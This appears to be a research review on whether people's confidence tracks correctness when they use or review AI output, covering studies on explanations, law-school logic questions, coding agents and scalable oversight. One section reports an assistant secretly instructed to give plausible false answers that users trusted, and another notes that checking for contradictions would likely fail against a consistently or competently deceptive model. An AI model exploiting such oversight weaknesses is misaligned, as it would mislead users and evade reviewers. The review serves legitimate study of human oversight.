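These studies mostly concern people's verdicts on the AI's answer, but *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) examines people's confidence in their own answers, which is design (c). In the study, 124 people each labelled three short news extracts as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw GPT-4o's label with either a one-sentence explanation or three bullet points, and answered again.

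Average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75. The table separates the results by whether the AI's label matched the reference label, which was the political leaning the media-rating service AllSides assigns to the publisher.

| | AI matched the reference label | AI differed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Change in confidence | +0.46 | +0.45 |
| Participants matching the reference label, before and after | 68% → 76% | 26% → 18% |

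People's confidence rose as much in the situation where the AI's help moved their answers further from the reference labels as in the one where it moved them closer. Participants changed 20% of their labels after reading explanations with three bullet points and 8% after reading single-sentence explanations, but the longer explanations did not raise confidence significantly more.

A rise in confidence can be reasonable here, because participants had already agreed with the AI on 61% of the extracts, and a second opinion that matches one's own is normally a reason to be surer. But participants apparently couldn't tell when the second opinion was poor. Everyone also read the extract a second time, and no group did so without the AI, so some of the increase may come from rereading.

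The main weakness is the reference labels, which reflect each publisher's general leaning and may not fit a 77-word extract. Two trained annotators, working independently, matched the labels on 90% and 82% of the articles. Wang and colleagues therefore avoid calling the labels correct. They also group confidence by whether the AI matched the reference label, not by whether the participant did, so the results don't measure metacognitive sensitivity.

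### Explanations of how the AI works in general

*Knowing (Not) to Know* found that an explanation can help people judge their own ability. Before the task, half of the participants saw plots of how each piece of information, such as a flat's size or a borrower's income, affected an AI's predictions on average, along with three worked examples. These explanations did not defend any answer in the test. Participants then chose which cases to predict themselves and which to hand to the AI, without seeing its predictions. The study measured their confidence in their own unaided predictions.

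In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents estimated the asking prices of four flats, and an estimate counted as correct if it was within 10%. Without an explanation, agents expected 54% of their estimates to be correct, but only about 11% were. With the explanation, expectations fell to 44%, and accuracy did not change significantly. Average overconfidence fell from 43 to 29 percentage points.

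When people are very overconfident, almost anything discouraging will bring their confidence closer to their performance, so better calibration is weak evidence that an explanation was informative. To show that an explanation helps people recognize their errors, a researcher has to find that their confidence falls more in cases where they do badly.

The second experiment tested this with 152 finance and insurance workers, not counting those excluded for inattention. They predicted whether borrowers had repaid their loans and rated their confidence in each prediction. The researchers had used a separate group to sort the loans into those people usually judged correctly and those they didn't.

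| | Accuracy of the separate group | Confidence without explanation | Confidence with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans people usually judged well | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |
| Other loans | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |

Confidence fell by 6.5 points on the hard loans and 3.6 on the easy ones, so the gap between them grew from 2.3 to 5.2 points. When participants decided without seeing the loan's details, confidence fell by about the same amount for both kinds, which suggests that the extra fall on hard loans came from something people noticed in those details.

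This gain in sensitivity is real but partial, since accuracy on the two kinds of loan differed by 34 points and confidence still differed by only five. The gain may also reflect only a better sense of which loans are hard to judge, as it could in any batch that mixes easy and hard cases. People were already underconfident on the loans they judged well, and the explanation made them more so. The working-paper version describes this as a potential downside of correcting overconfidence.

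Confidence fell mainly among people who reported that the AI's approach differed from their own, and hardly changed among those who saw a close match. The researchers did not assign people to these groups, so other differences between them could explain the result. But the result makes sense, because learning that an accurate model gives weight to something you ignored is evidence that your own method has a flaw. If the model had learned a spurious pattern, the same surprise would have lowered people's confidence for no good reason.

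The contrast with the other studies thus depends less on how much the AI explains than on what readers can learn from the explanation. A justification for a particular answer is informative only if it tends to be worse when the answer is wrong and readers can tell. GPT-3.5's explanations barely met the first condition for lay readers, and the altered GPT-5 outputs met the first but not the second. General plots avoid this problem because they contain no argument for a particular answer, and so does an assistant that supplies evidence without a verdict.

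Such plots would not necessarily improve oversight. Participants who doubted themselves could turn only to the AI, and the explanation increased the share of loans they handed over to it from 54% to 59%. That helped in the experiment, where overall accuracy rose from 63% to 66%. But a reviewer's job is to catch the AI's errors, and one who responds to self-doubt by deferring to the AI will let more of them through.

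## Whether confidence still tracks correctness when people have AI help

In much AI-assisted work, people produce an answer with the AI's help and submit it as their own without a separate review step. The relevant rating is therefore their confidence in the final answer, which is design (c) in the first section. Testing whether AI help makes that confidence less informative requires ratings of individual answers from people who did the same task with and without AI. Few studies collect ratings under both conditions. The most useful one used questions from a law-school entrance exam.

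### Logic questions with ChatGPT

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people 20 multiple-choice logic questions from the US Law School Admission Test. Each question appeared beside a chat window with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and participants had to send it at least one prompt before answering. After each answer, they used a 100-step slider to rate their confidence that it was correct. At the end, they estimated how many of the 20 they had got right.

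Participants averaged 12.98 correct answers. In an earlier sample, 3,543 people answered the same questions without AI and averaged 9.45, so AI help seems to have added about three and a half correct answers. But GPT-4o alone averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, so the average participant fell slightly short of the deference baseline. Participants also overestimated their own scores, putting them at 16.50 on average.

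This overestimate became the study's best-known result, but it is a calibration error and doesn't show that people had become unable to tell which answers were wrong. The quiz-taker in the first section was also far too confident, yet she gave every right answer a higher confidence rating than any wrong one.

Much of the overestimate may have come from overestimating ChatGPT. Participants thought that it would have solved 17.7 of the questions alone, about four more than it did. (That average is rough, because its spread implies that some people entered numbers above 20.) They were right that ChatGPT would score slightly higher alone than they did with its help, but they greatly overestimated both scores.

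The ratings of individual answers are more relevant to sensitivity. Confidence averaged 82.5 for correct answers and 77.0 for wrong ones, and the mean AUC was 0.62. Fernandes and colleagues calculate the AUC from confidence and correctness, so it is AUROC2. For 36 of the 246 participants, confidence separated correct from wrong answers no better than chance. Fernandes and colleagues call this very low sensitivity. However, the first study has no AUC for people without AI, so it can't show whether using AI caused the low sensitivity.

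### The same questions without AI

The second study had its own unaided group. The researchers recruited 250 people for each group and promised a bonus to anyone whose estimated total closely matched their score, though in the end everyone received it. The table shows the results.

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 245 | 207 |
| Correct answers, out of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
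| Participants' own estimate | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Confidence in correct answers | 85.95 | 77.57 |
| Confidence in mistaken answers | 82.57 | 73.04 |
| Mean AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

People with AI help were more confident in both their correct and mistaken answers, but their confidence separated the two as well as unaided people's did. AUC measures this separation, and the difference between the two groups' AUCs has a standard error of about 0.011. The 95% interval runs from about 0.01 lower with AI help to about 0.03 higher, so AI help is very unlikely to have made confidence a much worse guide to correctness on this task.

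The second study also found no clear difference between the AI users and the unaided group in how much they overestimated their totals. In the first study's statistical model, by contrast, bias was about twice as large with AI as in the earlier unaided sample.

Fernandes and colleagues excluded 43 people from the unaided group but only five from the AI group, mostly for finishing too fast. If people who rush give less informative ratings, removing them raised the unaided group's AUC and made the AI group's result look slightly worse by comparison.

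Although the two groups' AUCs were equal, the AI group's efficiency was probably lower. The AI group answered 67% of questions correctly and the unaided group 49%, and an ideal observer's AUC rises with accuracy, so the same AUC is further from the ideal when accuracy is higher. In the worked example, the assisted reviewer's efficiency likewise halved while their sensitivity stayed about the same. Fernandes and colleagues don't report an efficiency score, and the standard meta-d' model doesn't fit questions with more than two options.

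The two AUCs may also measure different skills. The unaided group's 0.61 reflects how well people can tell that their own reasoning has failed, but when someone adopts the AI's answer, their confidence reflects how well they can tell that the AI is wrong. In the first study, 59% of participants described relying heavily on the AI, often pasting in the question and accepting the reply. The 110 weakest participants averaged 10.8 and the other 136 all scored 14, 15 or 16, as we would expect if many people submitted GPT-4o's answers and it kept missing the same few questions. The AI group's AUC of 0.62 is close to the 0.59 to 0.60 that Steyvers and colleagues found for people who only read a model's explanations.

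Two secondary findings also concern calibration. Without AI, the weakest performers overestimated themselves the most (the Dunning–Kruger effect). With AI, this pattern no longer appeared in the statistical model. People who gave themselves higher ratings for technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores more. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a summary from Aalto University, the lead researchers' institution, presents this as surprising. The correlations were only about 0.2. In the second study, higher self-rated technical knowledge also went with a lower AUC (−0.21), but in the first study that correlation was weaker (−0.10) and not significant.

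### Better calibration can come from copying

AI help can also improve calibration without making people more critical. In one experiment in *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 159 people predicted strangers' incomes. They first made 20 predictions alone, with feedback on their accuracy and confidence. They then made 20 more, either alone, with AI advice after giving their own answer, or with advice tailored to how well calibrated they had been.

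Both kinds of advice made people more accurate, but only the version that always came after the person's own answer improved their calibration. Cau and Spano think calibration improved because people moved towards the AI's predictions and its displayed confidence. Someone who copies a well-calibrated AI's confidence becomes better calibrated without assessing the advice. The study measured calibration error but not sensitivity, so it can't show whether these people became better at recognizing their mistakes.

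### Advice labelled as human or AI

People may monitor themselves less closely when they believe advice comes from a machine. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), 295 participants looked at 80 faces, decided whether each was real or computer-generated, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A card beside each face gave a prediction, which some participants believed came from people and others believed came from an AI.

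The researchers had made up all the predictions, and half were wrong. They prepared two sets of cards, so that a face with a correct prediction in one set had an incorrect one in the other. Errors in the guidance were therefore unrelated to how hard a face was to judge.

Participants followed 76% of the correct predictions and 43% of the incorrect ones. The study's d' counts following a correct prediction as a hit and following an incorrect one as a false alarm, so it measures error detection as the first section defined it. It came to 0.94 with human guidance and 0.87 with AI guidance, with no significant difference. (Pearson and colleagues interpret these scores as the ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones, and the negative criterion as a leaning towards "real". Given how they count hits and false alarms, it is a leaning towards following the guidance.)

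Meta-d' was 0.09 with human guidance (95% interval 0.04 to 0.18) and 0.13 with AI guidance (0.03 to 0.18), so there is no sign that the AI label made confidence less informative.

Both meta-d' values are extremely low. Dividing them by d' gives efficiencies of roughly 0.10 and 0.15, and an ideal observer with a d' of 0.1 would have an AUROC2 of only about 0.52. If these figures are right, it is hard to defend Pearson and colleagues' conclusion that participants had a good understanding of their capabilities. But the paper also reports that accuracy rose with confidence in both groups, which is hard to reconcile with such low values. I would trust the similarity between the groups more than the values themselves.

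The experiment had no unaided group, so it is unknown whether either kind of advice made confidence less informative than no advice. The baseline accuracy of 67% came from an earlier study of the same faces, and participants with guidance scored 66%.

### After the AI has gone

Maier and colleagues studied deskilling, the loss of skills through relying on AI. They had people practise ten fraction problems, then take the six-question test described earlier. Mean AUROC2 on the test was 0.75 for people who had practised without AI and 0.70 for those who had practised with an ordinary AI assistant, which might seem to show a fall in sensitivity.

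However, nobody had AI help during the test, so the scores reflect the after-effects of practising with AI rather than how well people monitor answers they produce with it. The difference could also easily be due to chance. Its standard error is about 0.05, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.14 to a rise of 0.04, even before allowing for the many people whose AUROC2 was undefined. The five groups did not differ significantly.

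The assistant gave hints by default and complete answers only on request, which would also have weakened any after-effect. Nearly a third of the group with the ordinary assistant never used it, and only 39% asked for at least one complete answer. This group got more of the practice problems right than the group without AI (77% against 68%), but did no better on the test (62% against 65%).

Practising with AI did not leave people overconfident either. Both groups predicted lower test scores than they achieved, by about half a question after practice with the ordinary assistant and by nearly a whole question after practice without AI. The doctoral dissertation *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration* (Ballotti, 2026) similarly found that statistics students who always had access to AI during practice predicted lower scores on an unaided test than those who never did. People may overestimate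 what they achieve with AI but remain modest about what they can do without it.

Two of Maier's five groups received feedback after each problem on how they had used the assistant. Among the groups with an assistant, people who received this feedback asked for fewer complete answers and scored higher on the test, but the differences in AUROC2 were again not significant. People can evidently use AI more sensibly without their confidence ratings becoming measurably more informative about whether their answers are correct.

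### An assistant that starts to deceive

The most striking mismatch between confidence and accuracy appears in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026). The 917 participants used short video clips to answer nine questions about news and history, in three rounds of three, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. About two-thirds also had a chat assistant, built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, that had processed the videos.

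For about half of the people with an assistant, the researchers secretly instructed it to give plausible but false answers in the third and last round. Its accuracy fell from at least 90% in the first two rounds to about 10% or less in the third.

Participants could still watch the videos, but in the deceptive round they skipped the relevant part for 45% of the questions about the shortest clips and 60% of those about longer ones. They answered only about 20% of those questions correctly. When they did watch the relevant part, their accuracy was only five to nine percentage points below that of the group without AI.

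Average confidence was around 4.5 out of 5 in every condition. It was slightly lower when people hadn't watched the relevant part, but having an assistant, whether honest or deceptive, made almost no difference.

Participants had reason to trust the assistant in the third round, since it had a good record and there was no sign that it had changed. The result shows that confidence based on an AI's past reliability can be badly wrong when that reliability drops.

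Møller and colleagues don't report an AUC, but their results suggest that confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. With the longer clips, people in the deceptive round were right about 81% of the time if they had watched the relevant part and about 20% if they hadn't, yet their confidence differed only modestly between the two cases. People chose for themselves whether to watch, so we can't attribute the whole accuracy gap to watching.

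Some people did become suspicious. With the shortest clips, people consulted the assistant and then watched the relevant part of the video on 16% of questions in the deceptive round, compared with 8% for people whose assistant stayed honest. With longer clips, the figures were 14% and 10%. Someone who doubts an answer, checks the video and corrects the mistake has good reason to finish with high confidence, so ratings collected only at the end don't capture doubts that people have already acted on.

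### Four explanations for less informative confidence

None of these experiments establishes that AI help lowers AUROC2. But efficiency probably fell in the law-school study, and people were very confident in the deceptive assistant's false answers. AI help could make confidence less informative in at least four ways, which need different remedies.

#### The remaining mistakes are harder to see

AI help may remove the mistakes people would have noticed anyway. In this invented example, a person answers 100 questions with and without AI and rates each answer as confident or doubtful.

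| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (confident) | 60 (48) | 80 (64) |
| Obvious mistakes (confident) | 25 (5) | 5 (1) |
| Subtle mistakes (confident) | 15 (12) | 15 (12) |
| AUROC2 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

In both conditions, this person doubts 80% of their obvious mistakes and 20% of their subtle ones. AUROC2 falls only because the AI has removed most of the obvious mistakes.

A researcher could test this explanation by checking whether people who got a question wrong were less confident than people who got the same question right. If the difference is as large with AI as without it, the overall fall came from the mix of mistakes. Fernandes and colleagues gave both groups the same 20 questions and have published their data, so this analysis should be possible.

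The deceptive assistant gave false answers to the same pool of questions that an honest assistant answered correctly, so the mistakes can't be explained as just the hard cases left over after the AI had handled the easy ones.

#### Confidence bunches near the top of the scale

If AI help makes people more confident about everything, many of their ratings may reach the top of the scale. An average of 4.5 on a five-point scale, as in the video study, means that at least half of the ratings were 5.

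Confidence ratings can bunch together without reducing AUROC2 if the scale is fine enough to preserve their order. In the law-school study, the gap between average confidence in correct and mistaken answers was 4.5 points without AI and 3.4 points with it, but the AUC did not fall. A researcher who looked only at the averages would have reported a loss of sensitivity.

Bunching may also have affected some people. In the second law-school study, AI users with higher average confidence tended to have lower AUCs (a correlation of −0.23), although the correlation was only −0.08 in the first study. A scale with more steps near certainty would show whether people were distinguishing between answers they had rated equally. So would asking them to rank their answers or choose the five they most wanted to recheck.

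#### The evidence comes from the AI that made the mistake

People who work out an answer themselves may notice that it conflicts with something else they know. *I know that I know*, a study of metacognition, notes that confidence and decisions may rely on partly separate processing. If so, a person can have good grounds for doubting an answer even when the process that produced it went wrong.

Someone who copies an AI's answer may have no second source of evidence about whether it is right. If the AI has misread a question, its explanation will usually support the misreading, and the person's confidence will rest on the same error as their answer. Even a perfect confidence scale wouldn't reveal the error, because the person would have no reason to doubt the answer.

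This explanation fits the video study well, because people who skipped the relevant part had little besides the assistant's answer to rely on. It also fits the bunched scores in the law-school study. If it is right, confidence should be less informative when people adopt the AI's answer than when they work out their own. To test this, researchers need to record the AI's answer on every trial and, ideally, ask for the person's own answer before showing it.

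People who adopt an answer may differ from those who don't, so the better test is to give independent evidence to a random subset of people. In the video study, the researchers could have automatically played the relevant ten seconds to a random half of the people who asked the assistant.

#### People put in less effort

Or people may think less when an AI is available. Aalto University reports that participants in the law-school study rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, and that this may have left them without cues for judging their confidence. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that requiring several prompts might help.

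The evidence on effort is mixed. The first law-school study recorded 11,944 prompts for 4,920 answers, or about 2.4 each, though roughly three-quarters of the prompts were copies of the question. A few heavy users may account for the difference from Aalto's description. In the second study, the AI group took about 52 minutes and the unaided group about 25. The AI group spent some of the extra time using the chat and filling in an additional questionnaire, so the difference doesn't prove that they thought harder, but they weren't rushing. In the video study, however, AI help saved time.

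A bonus for accurate self-assessment made no apparent difference, since the AI users' mean AUC was 0.62 in both law-school studies. This is only weak evidence against the effort explanation, because the bonus depended on the estimated total and gave participants no direct incentive to rate each answer carefully.

A better test would pay people for informative ratings of each answer, or require half of them to attempt the question before seeing the AI's reply. The researcher would also need to interpret the M-ratio carefully. *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* found, in simulations and experiments, that the score depends on how cautiously people decide. If AI users settle on answers more quickly, their M-ratio could change even if they are just as good at detecting their own mistakes.

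#### Telling them apart

The last two explanations are particularly hard to separate because people usually get independent evidence by making an effort. Those who watched the video worked harder and also saw something the assistant couldn't distort. A researcher would have to vary effort and independent evidence separately, as in the last two rows here.

| Explanation | What should make the loss of sensitivity shrink or disappear |
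|---|---|
| Remaining mistakes are harder to see | Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question |
| Confidence bunches near the top | A finer scale, or ranking answers by confidence |
| Evidence comes from the AI | Independent evidence that takes no extra effort to obtain |
| Less effort | More work on the same material, with no new evidence |

### Whether any study varies help in steps

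Most of these experiments compare having AI help with having none, or one source of advice with another. None of them both assigns people to graded amounts of help and records their confidence in each answer.

Maier and colleagues come close to testing whether confidence tracks correctness at different levels of AI help. They sorted each practice problem by how much help the participant used: none, guidance on the method, an intermediate result, or the complete answer. But participants chose the level themselves, and those with less confidence in their ability asked for complete answers more often. A simple comparison between levels would therefore mix the effect of the help with differences between the people who chose it. The researchers also collected confidence ratings only during the test, when participants had no AI help.

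Ballotti assigned students different amounts of AI access (always, delayed or none), but asked them to predict a test score, not to rate individual answers. Maier and colleagues cite a controlled study which found that people stayed more mentally engaged with graded AI assistance than with full automation. Engagement is relevant to the effort explanation, but it doesn't show whether people are more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

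Varying how much the AI helps would help distinguish the explanations, because they predict different patterns. If people lose sensitivity mainly because their evidence comes from the AI, a hint about the method should reduce it only slightly, and the largest drop should come when the AI supplies the answer. If they lose it mainly because the AI removes obvious mistakes, sensitivity should drop each time the help removes more of them, whether or not the AI states an answer.

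## Reviewers who research, test and inspect AI output

Most people in the previous section's experiments had little to go on besides the AI's answer, so their confidence could hardly be a guide to when that answer was wrong. The obvious remedy is to have reviewers question the AI, search the web or run the code. Checking should help them find errors. It should also make their confidence more informative, because someone who has looked for an error and found none has better reason to be confident than someone who hasn't looked.

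How much a check helps reviewers judge an output depends on how diagnostic it is. A check is diagnostic if its result is likely to differ between right and wrong outputs. Suppose 80% of an AI's outputs are right, and a test fails half of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. The probability that an output is right is then 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%, if it passes, and zero if it fails. A test that passes everything leaves the probability at 80%, even if it took an hour to run. Reviewers who feel surer simply because they have checked will also feel surer when they are wrong.

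### Questioning the AI

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two experiments on checking with models from 2023. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They stated how likely each answer was to be correct before and after chatting with GPT-3.5. They were not allowed to use outside sources. They were advised to ask about specific facts and to reset the chat so that an earlier mistake could not influence GPT-3.5's later replies.

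The researchers had tested the model on every question beforehand, and they gave each participant three questions the model had answered correctly and one it hadn't. Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% after it. This was a large improvement, but they would have scored 75% by always deferring to the model's original answers.

Recchia and colleagues found that, on average, the chat moved people towards the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, but less strongly when it was wrong. They measured changes of belief in log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability a person gave to the AI's answer. Log-odds rose by an average of 1.51 when the answer was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who began at 50% would have ended at 82% and 69% respectively.

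Participants overruled the AI on 72 of the 192 questions it had got wrong. Given their overall accuracy, they must also have failed to adopt about 18% of its right answers, which makes d' roughly 0.6. The researchers read the 72 conversations. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 had supported the right answer during the conversation, so there was no error to catch. Another 12 had various explanations, such as participants apparently entering the opposite of what they meant. In the remaining 40, participants had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from separate replies, or both. Questioning therefore exposed 40 of the model's 192 errors, or about a fifth.

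Contradictions help reviewers spot wrong answers only if a model contradicts itself more often when it is wrong. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would probably fail with a model that was consistently mistaken or competently deceptive.

Half of the participants also read model-written arguments for both answers before the chat. In an exploratory analysis, these participants were more accurate than the others when the AI was wrong. They also moved less towards the AI's answer overall, by 1.07 instead of 1.60. But the difference between their responses to right and wrong answers was not significantly larger than the other group's, so the arguments may mainly have made them more sceptical.

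A calibration score would have favoured the other group, which had not read the arguments. Their Brier score, the average squared error of their stated probabilities, was 0.33, compared with 0.38 for people who had read the arguments (lower is better). They deferred more confidently to an AI that was usually right, so their better score reflects the AI's record more than any skill at catching its errors.

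### Did questioning explain an earlier success?

The experiment followed up an influential 2022 result from Bowman and colleagues. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, they found that people who chatted with a language model outperformed both the model alone and people working alone, and suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had contributed.

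*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the shorter published version of the research, reanalysed those conversations. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. They did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

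This strategy requires people to judge only what they themselves know, not whether the AI's reasoning is sound. It stops helping once the AI knows everything the person does. It would already have failed in the 2025 experiment, because participants who said before the chat that they were doing more than guessing were right only 60% of the time. They would have done better to accept the AI's answer.

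The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, because people presumably asked more about harder questions and would then have made more mistakes after long conversations even if talking to the model helped. The explanation also doesn't account for Bowman's second task, in which participants answered questions about long stories they had no time to read in full. People with the model again outperformed the model alone on that task, and the number of messages had no clear relation to accuracy.

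### Researching the answer online

For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers who had already completed a small version of the task. Each worked through 48 two-choice questions over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. For each question, they stated a probability, read an answer with reasoning from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and stated a probability again. Then they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. About half of the participants also saw six research questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its answer.

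Final accuracy was 74% without these suggestions and 73% with them, so neither group beat the deference baseline of 75%. Ten other people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and another two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers may have brought the scores of both strong and weak researchers closer to the AI's own accuracy, though ten people are too few to establish this.

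Research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues plot these rises but don't give their sizes, which can be estimated from other published figures. Let R be the rise in log-odds on the AI's answer, from the first rating to the last, when the answer was right, and W the rise when it was wrong. For people without the suggestions, log-odds on the correct answer rose by 1.17 on average, which must equal 0.75R − 0.25W. In the researchers' statistical model, R − W is 0.72, so R is about 1.98 and W about 1.26. Someone who started out 50% confident in the AI's answer would therefore end up about 88% confident if it was right and 78% confident if it was wrong.

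The same calculation for people with the suggestions gives about 1.75 and 1.25. The suggestions lowered their confidence in the AI's right answers but not in its wrong ones.

Much of the rise in confidence in wrong answers could be ordinary deference to the AI. If you have no idea which of two answers is right, and an AI that is right 75% of the time picks one, your confidence in that answer should go from 50% to 75%, a rise of 1.10 in log-odds. It is harder to explain why confidence in wrong answers kept rising during the research. A search that finds no evidence against an answer justifies slightly more confidence in it, but across all the wrong answers, the searches that do find such evidence should lower confidence by more than enough to offset this.

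Suppose a search contradicts 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. The reviewer's log-odds that an answer is right should rise by ln(0.95/0.70) = 0.31 after a search that finds no contradiction, and fall by ln(0.30/0.05) = 1.79 after one that does. The average change for wrong answers is 0.7 × 0.31 − 0.3 × 1.79, or about −0.32.

Participants' average went up instead. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. People may have become more confident whenever they confirmed any of the AI's claims, including those unrelated to its error. Some people may also have come to rely on the AI's track record only gradually.

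Participants' written comments fit both explanations. One person wrote that no information had "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another had struggled to understand a legal question and felt there was "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided", reasoning that AI is usually right.

The research helped somewhat. Log-odds on the correct answer rose by about 0.78 between the second and third ratings, roughly two-thirds of the total gain. But it rarely uncovered the AI's mistakes, partly because many of the suggested questions were unhelpful. Experts judged that only 39% of the questions suggested for the wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The figure was only 55% even for those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority.

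### Testing code

Code should be easier to check than a legal argument, because a reviewer can run it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that the supplied checks detected in two others, and had a silent defect that the checks missed in the remaining two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

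After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their final solution met all the requirements. They failed to fix the defect in 43 of the 71 tasks that had silent defects and usable results. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. In the first round of three tasks, confidence averaged 4.30 when participants had fixed a silent defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94.

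In 65 of the 71 tasks, these participants did at least one check of the code beyond the compulsory ones. The table groups the tasks by what this checking achieved.

| Result of the participant's checking | Tasks | Defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 | 0 |
| Did only generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 | 0 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 | 0 |
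| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 | 0 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and recognized it | 30 | 26 |
| Found the defect by a generic check or by reading the code | 2 | 2 |

Participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 tasks where a targeted check produced evidence of it, and in two of the other 36. In one billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing cancelled charges didn't necessarily show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero.

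Between the two rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. In the second round they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28% in the first. The rate of extra checks stayed at about 92%, but participants recognized the defect in 54% of tasks instead of 31%. Their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, so people can become much better at finding errors while remaining about as confident as before.

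### Time and thoroughness

Time spent and self-rated thoroughness distinguished fixed defects from missed ones better than confidence did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Their average rating of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions was 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. Of the sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated themselves more thorough on the task where they fixed it, and only one rated themselves more thorough on the task where they missed it.

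Time spent and self-rated thoroughness are less useful as warnings than they seem, because the differences in both could partly result from catching the defect. A reviewer who finds a defect has to spend time fixing it, and then has good reason to call themselves thorough.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) avoids the first problem because its participants had nothing to fix. In an online survey, 86 programmers judged assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and rejected 49% of the incorrect ones, which gives a d' of about 0.6 and a criterion of about 0.3. They took 123 seconds on average to reject an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one.

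Even here, some of the extra time may have come after the discovery. Ten other programmers thought aloud while doing the task. They often tried an example that would break an assertion, but usually to confirm a suspicion they already had.

The incorrect assertion that programmers found hardest to spot was about a function that returns the elements two lists share, without repeats. Only 10% of those who saw the assertion recognized that it was wrong. The assertion fails when a shared element appears twice in the first list, as with [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4]. Neither of the examples supplied with the function has a repeat in its first list, so working through them would have made the assertion look correct.

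Kaufman and colleagues asked programmers for a verdict and then for their confidence in it, which is design (b) from the first section. Average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether the programmer judged it correctly. That suggests very low metacognitive sensitivity. But an unbiased ideal observer with a d' of 0.6 would have an AUROC2 of only about 0.60, so even perfect self-monitoring would have produced only a modest difference in confidence between right and wrong verdicts.

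Comments describing the assertions didn't help either. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were less accurate than with an exact comment. They were also more confident than with no comment (4.25 versus 3.99).

### After a visible failure

An obvious failure might prompt people to check the next output more carefully. In the coding-agent experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra vigilance fades quickly, but stress that the evidence is preliminary.

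Participants who had not yet met a visible failure fixed 39% of silent defects. If the failure had made people more careful and the effect had then worn off, detection should have returned to about that level, but it fell to 9%. The 9% comes from only six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained significant after adjusting for task difficulty, but so few cases could easily exaggerate it.

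### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

The experts in *EduPanel* had an advantage over the programmers. They scored every video on ten criteria before they saw the AI's scores, so they could compare each AI score with their own independent judgment.

Their ratings of agreement separated planted errors from correct AI scores with an AUC of 0.77. They caught 44% of planted errors with a 10% false-alarm rate, which gives the d' of about 1.1 calculated in the first section. Under the usual assumptions, that d' implies an AUC of 0.79, close to the observed value. The d' is nearly twice that of the programmers judging assertions or the people questioning GPT-3.5, though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

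The researchers made the errors relatively easy to check by keeping only those that an expert could verify from the video and leaving out cases where the experts had no clear consensus. Detection rose with the size of the error, from 29% for errors of two points on the five-point scale to 55% for errors of four points.

An independent judgment helps only if the reviewer knows enough to make a good one. The narrator of one biology video placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI flagged the mistake.

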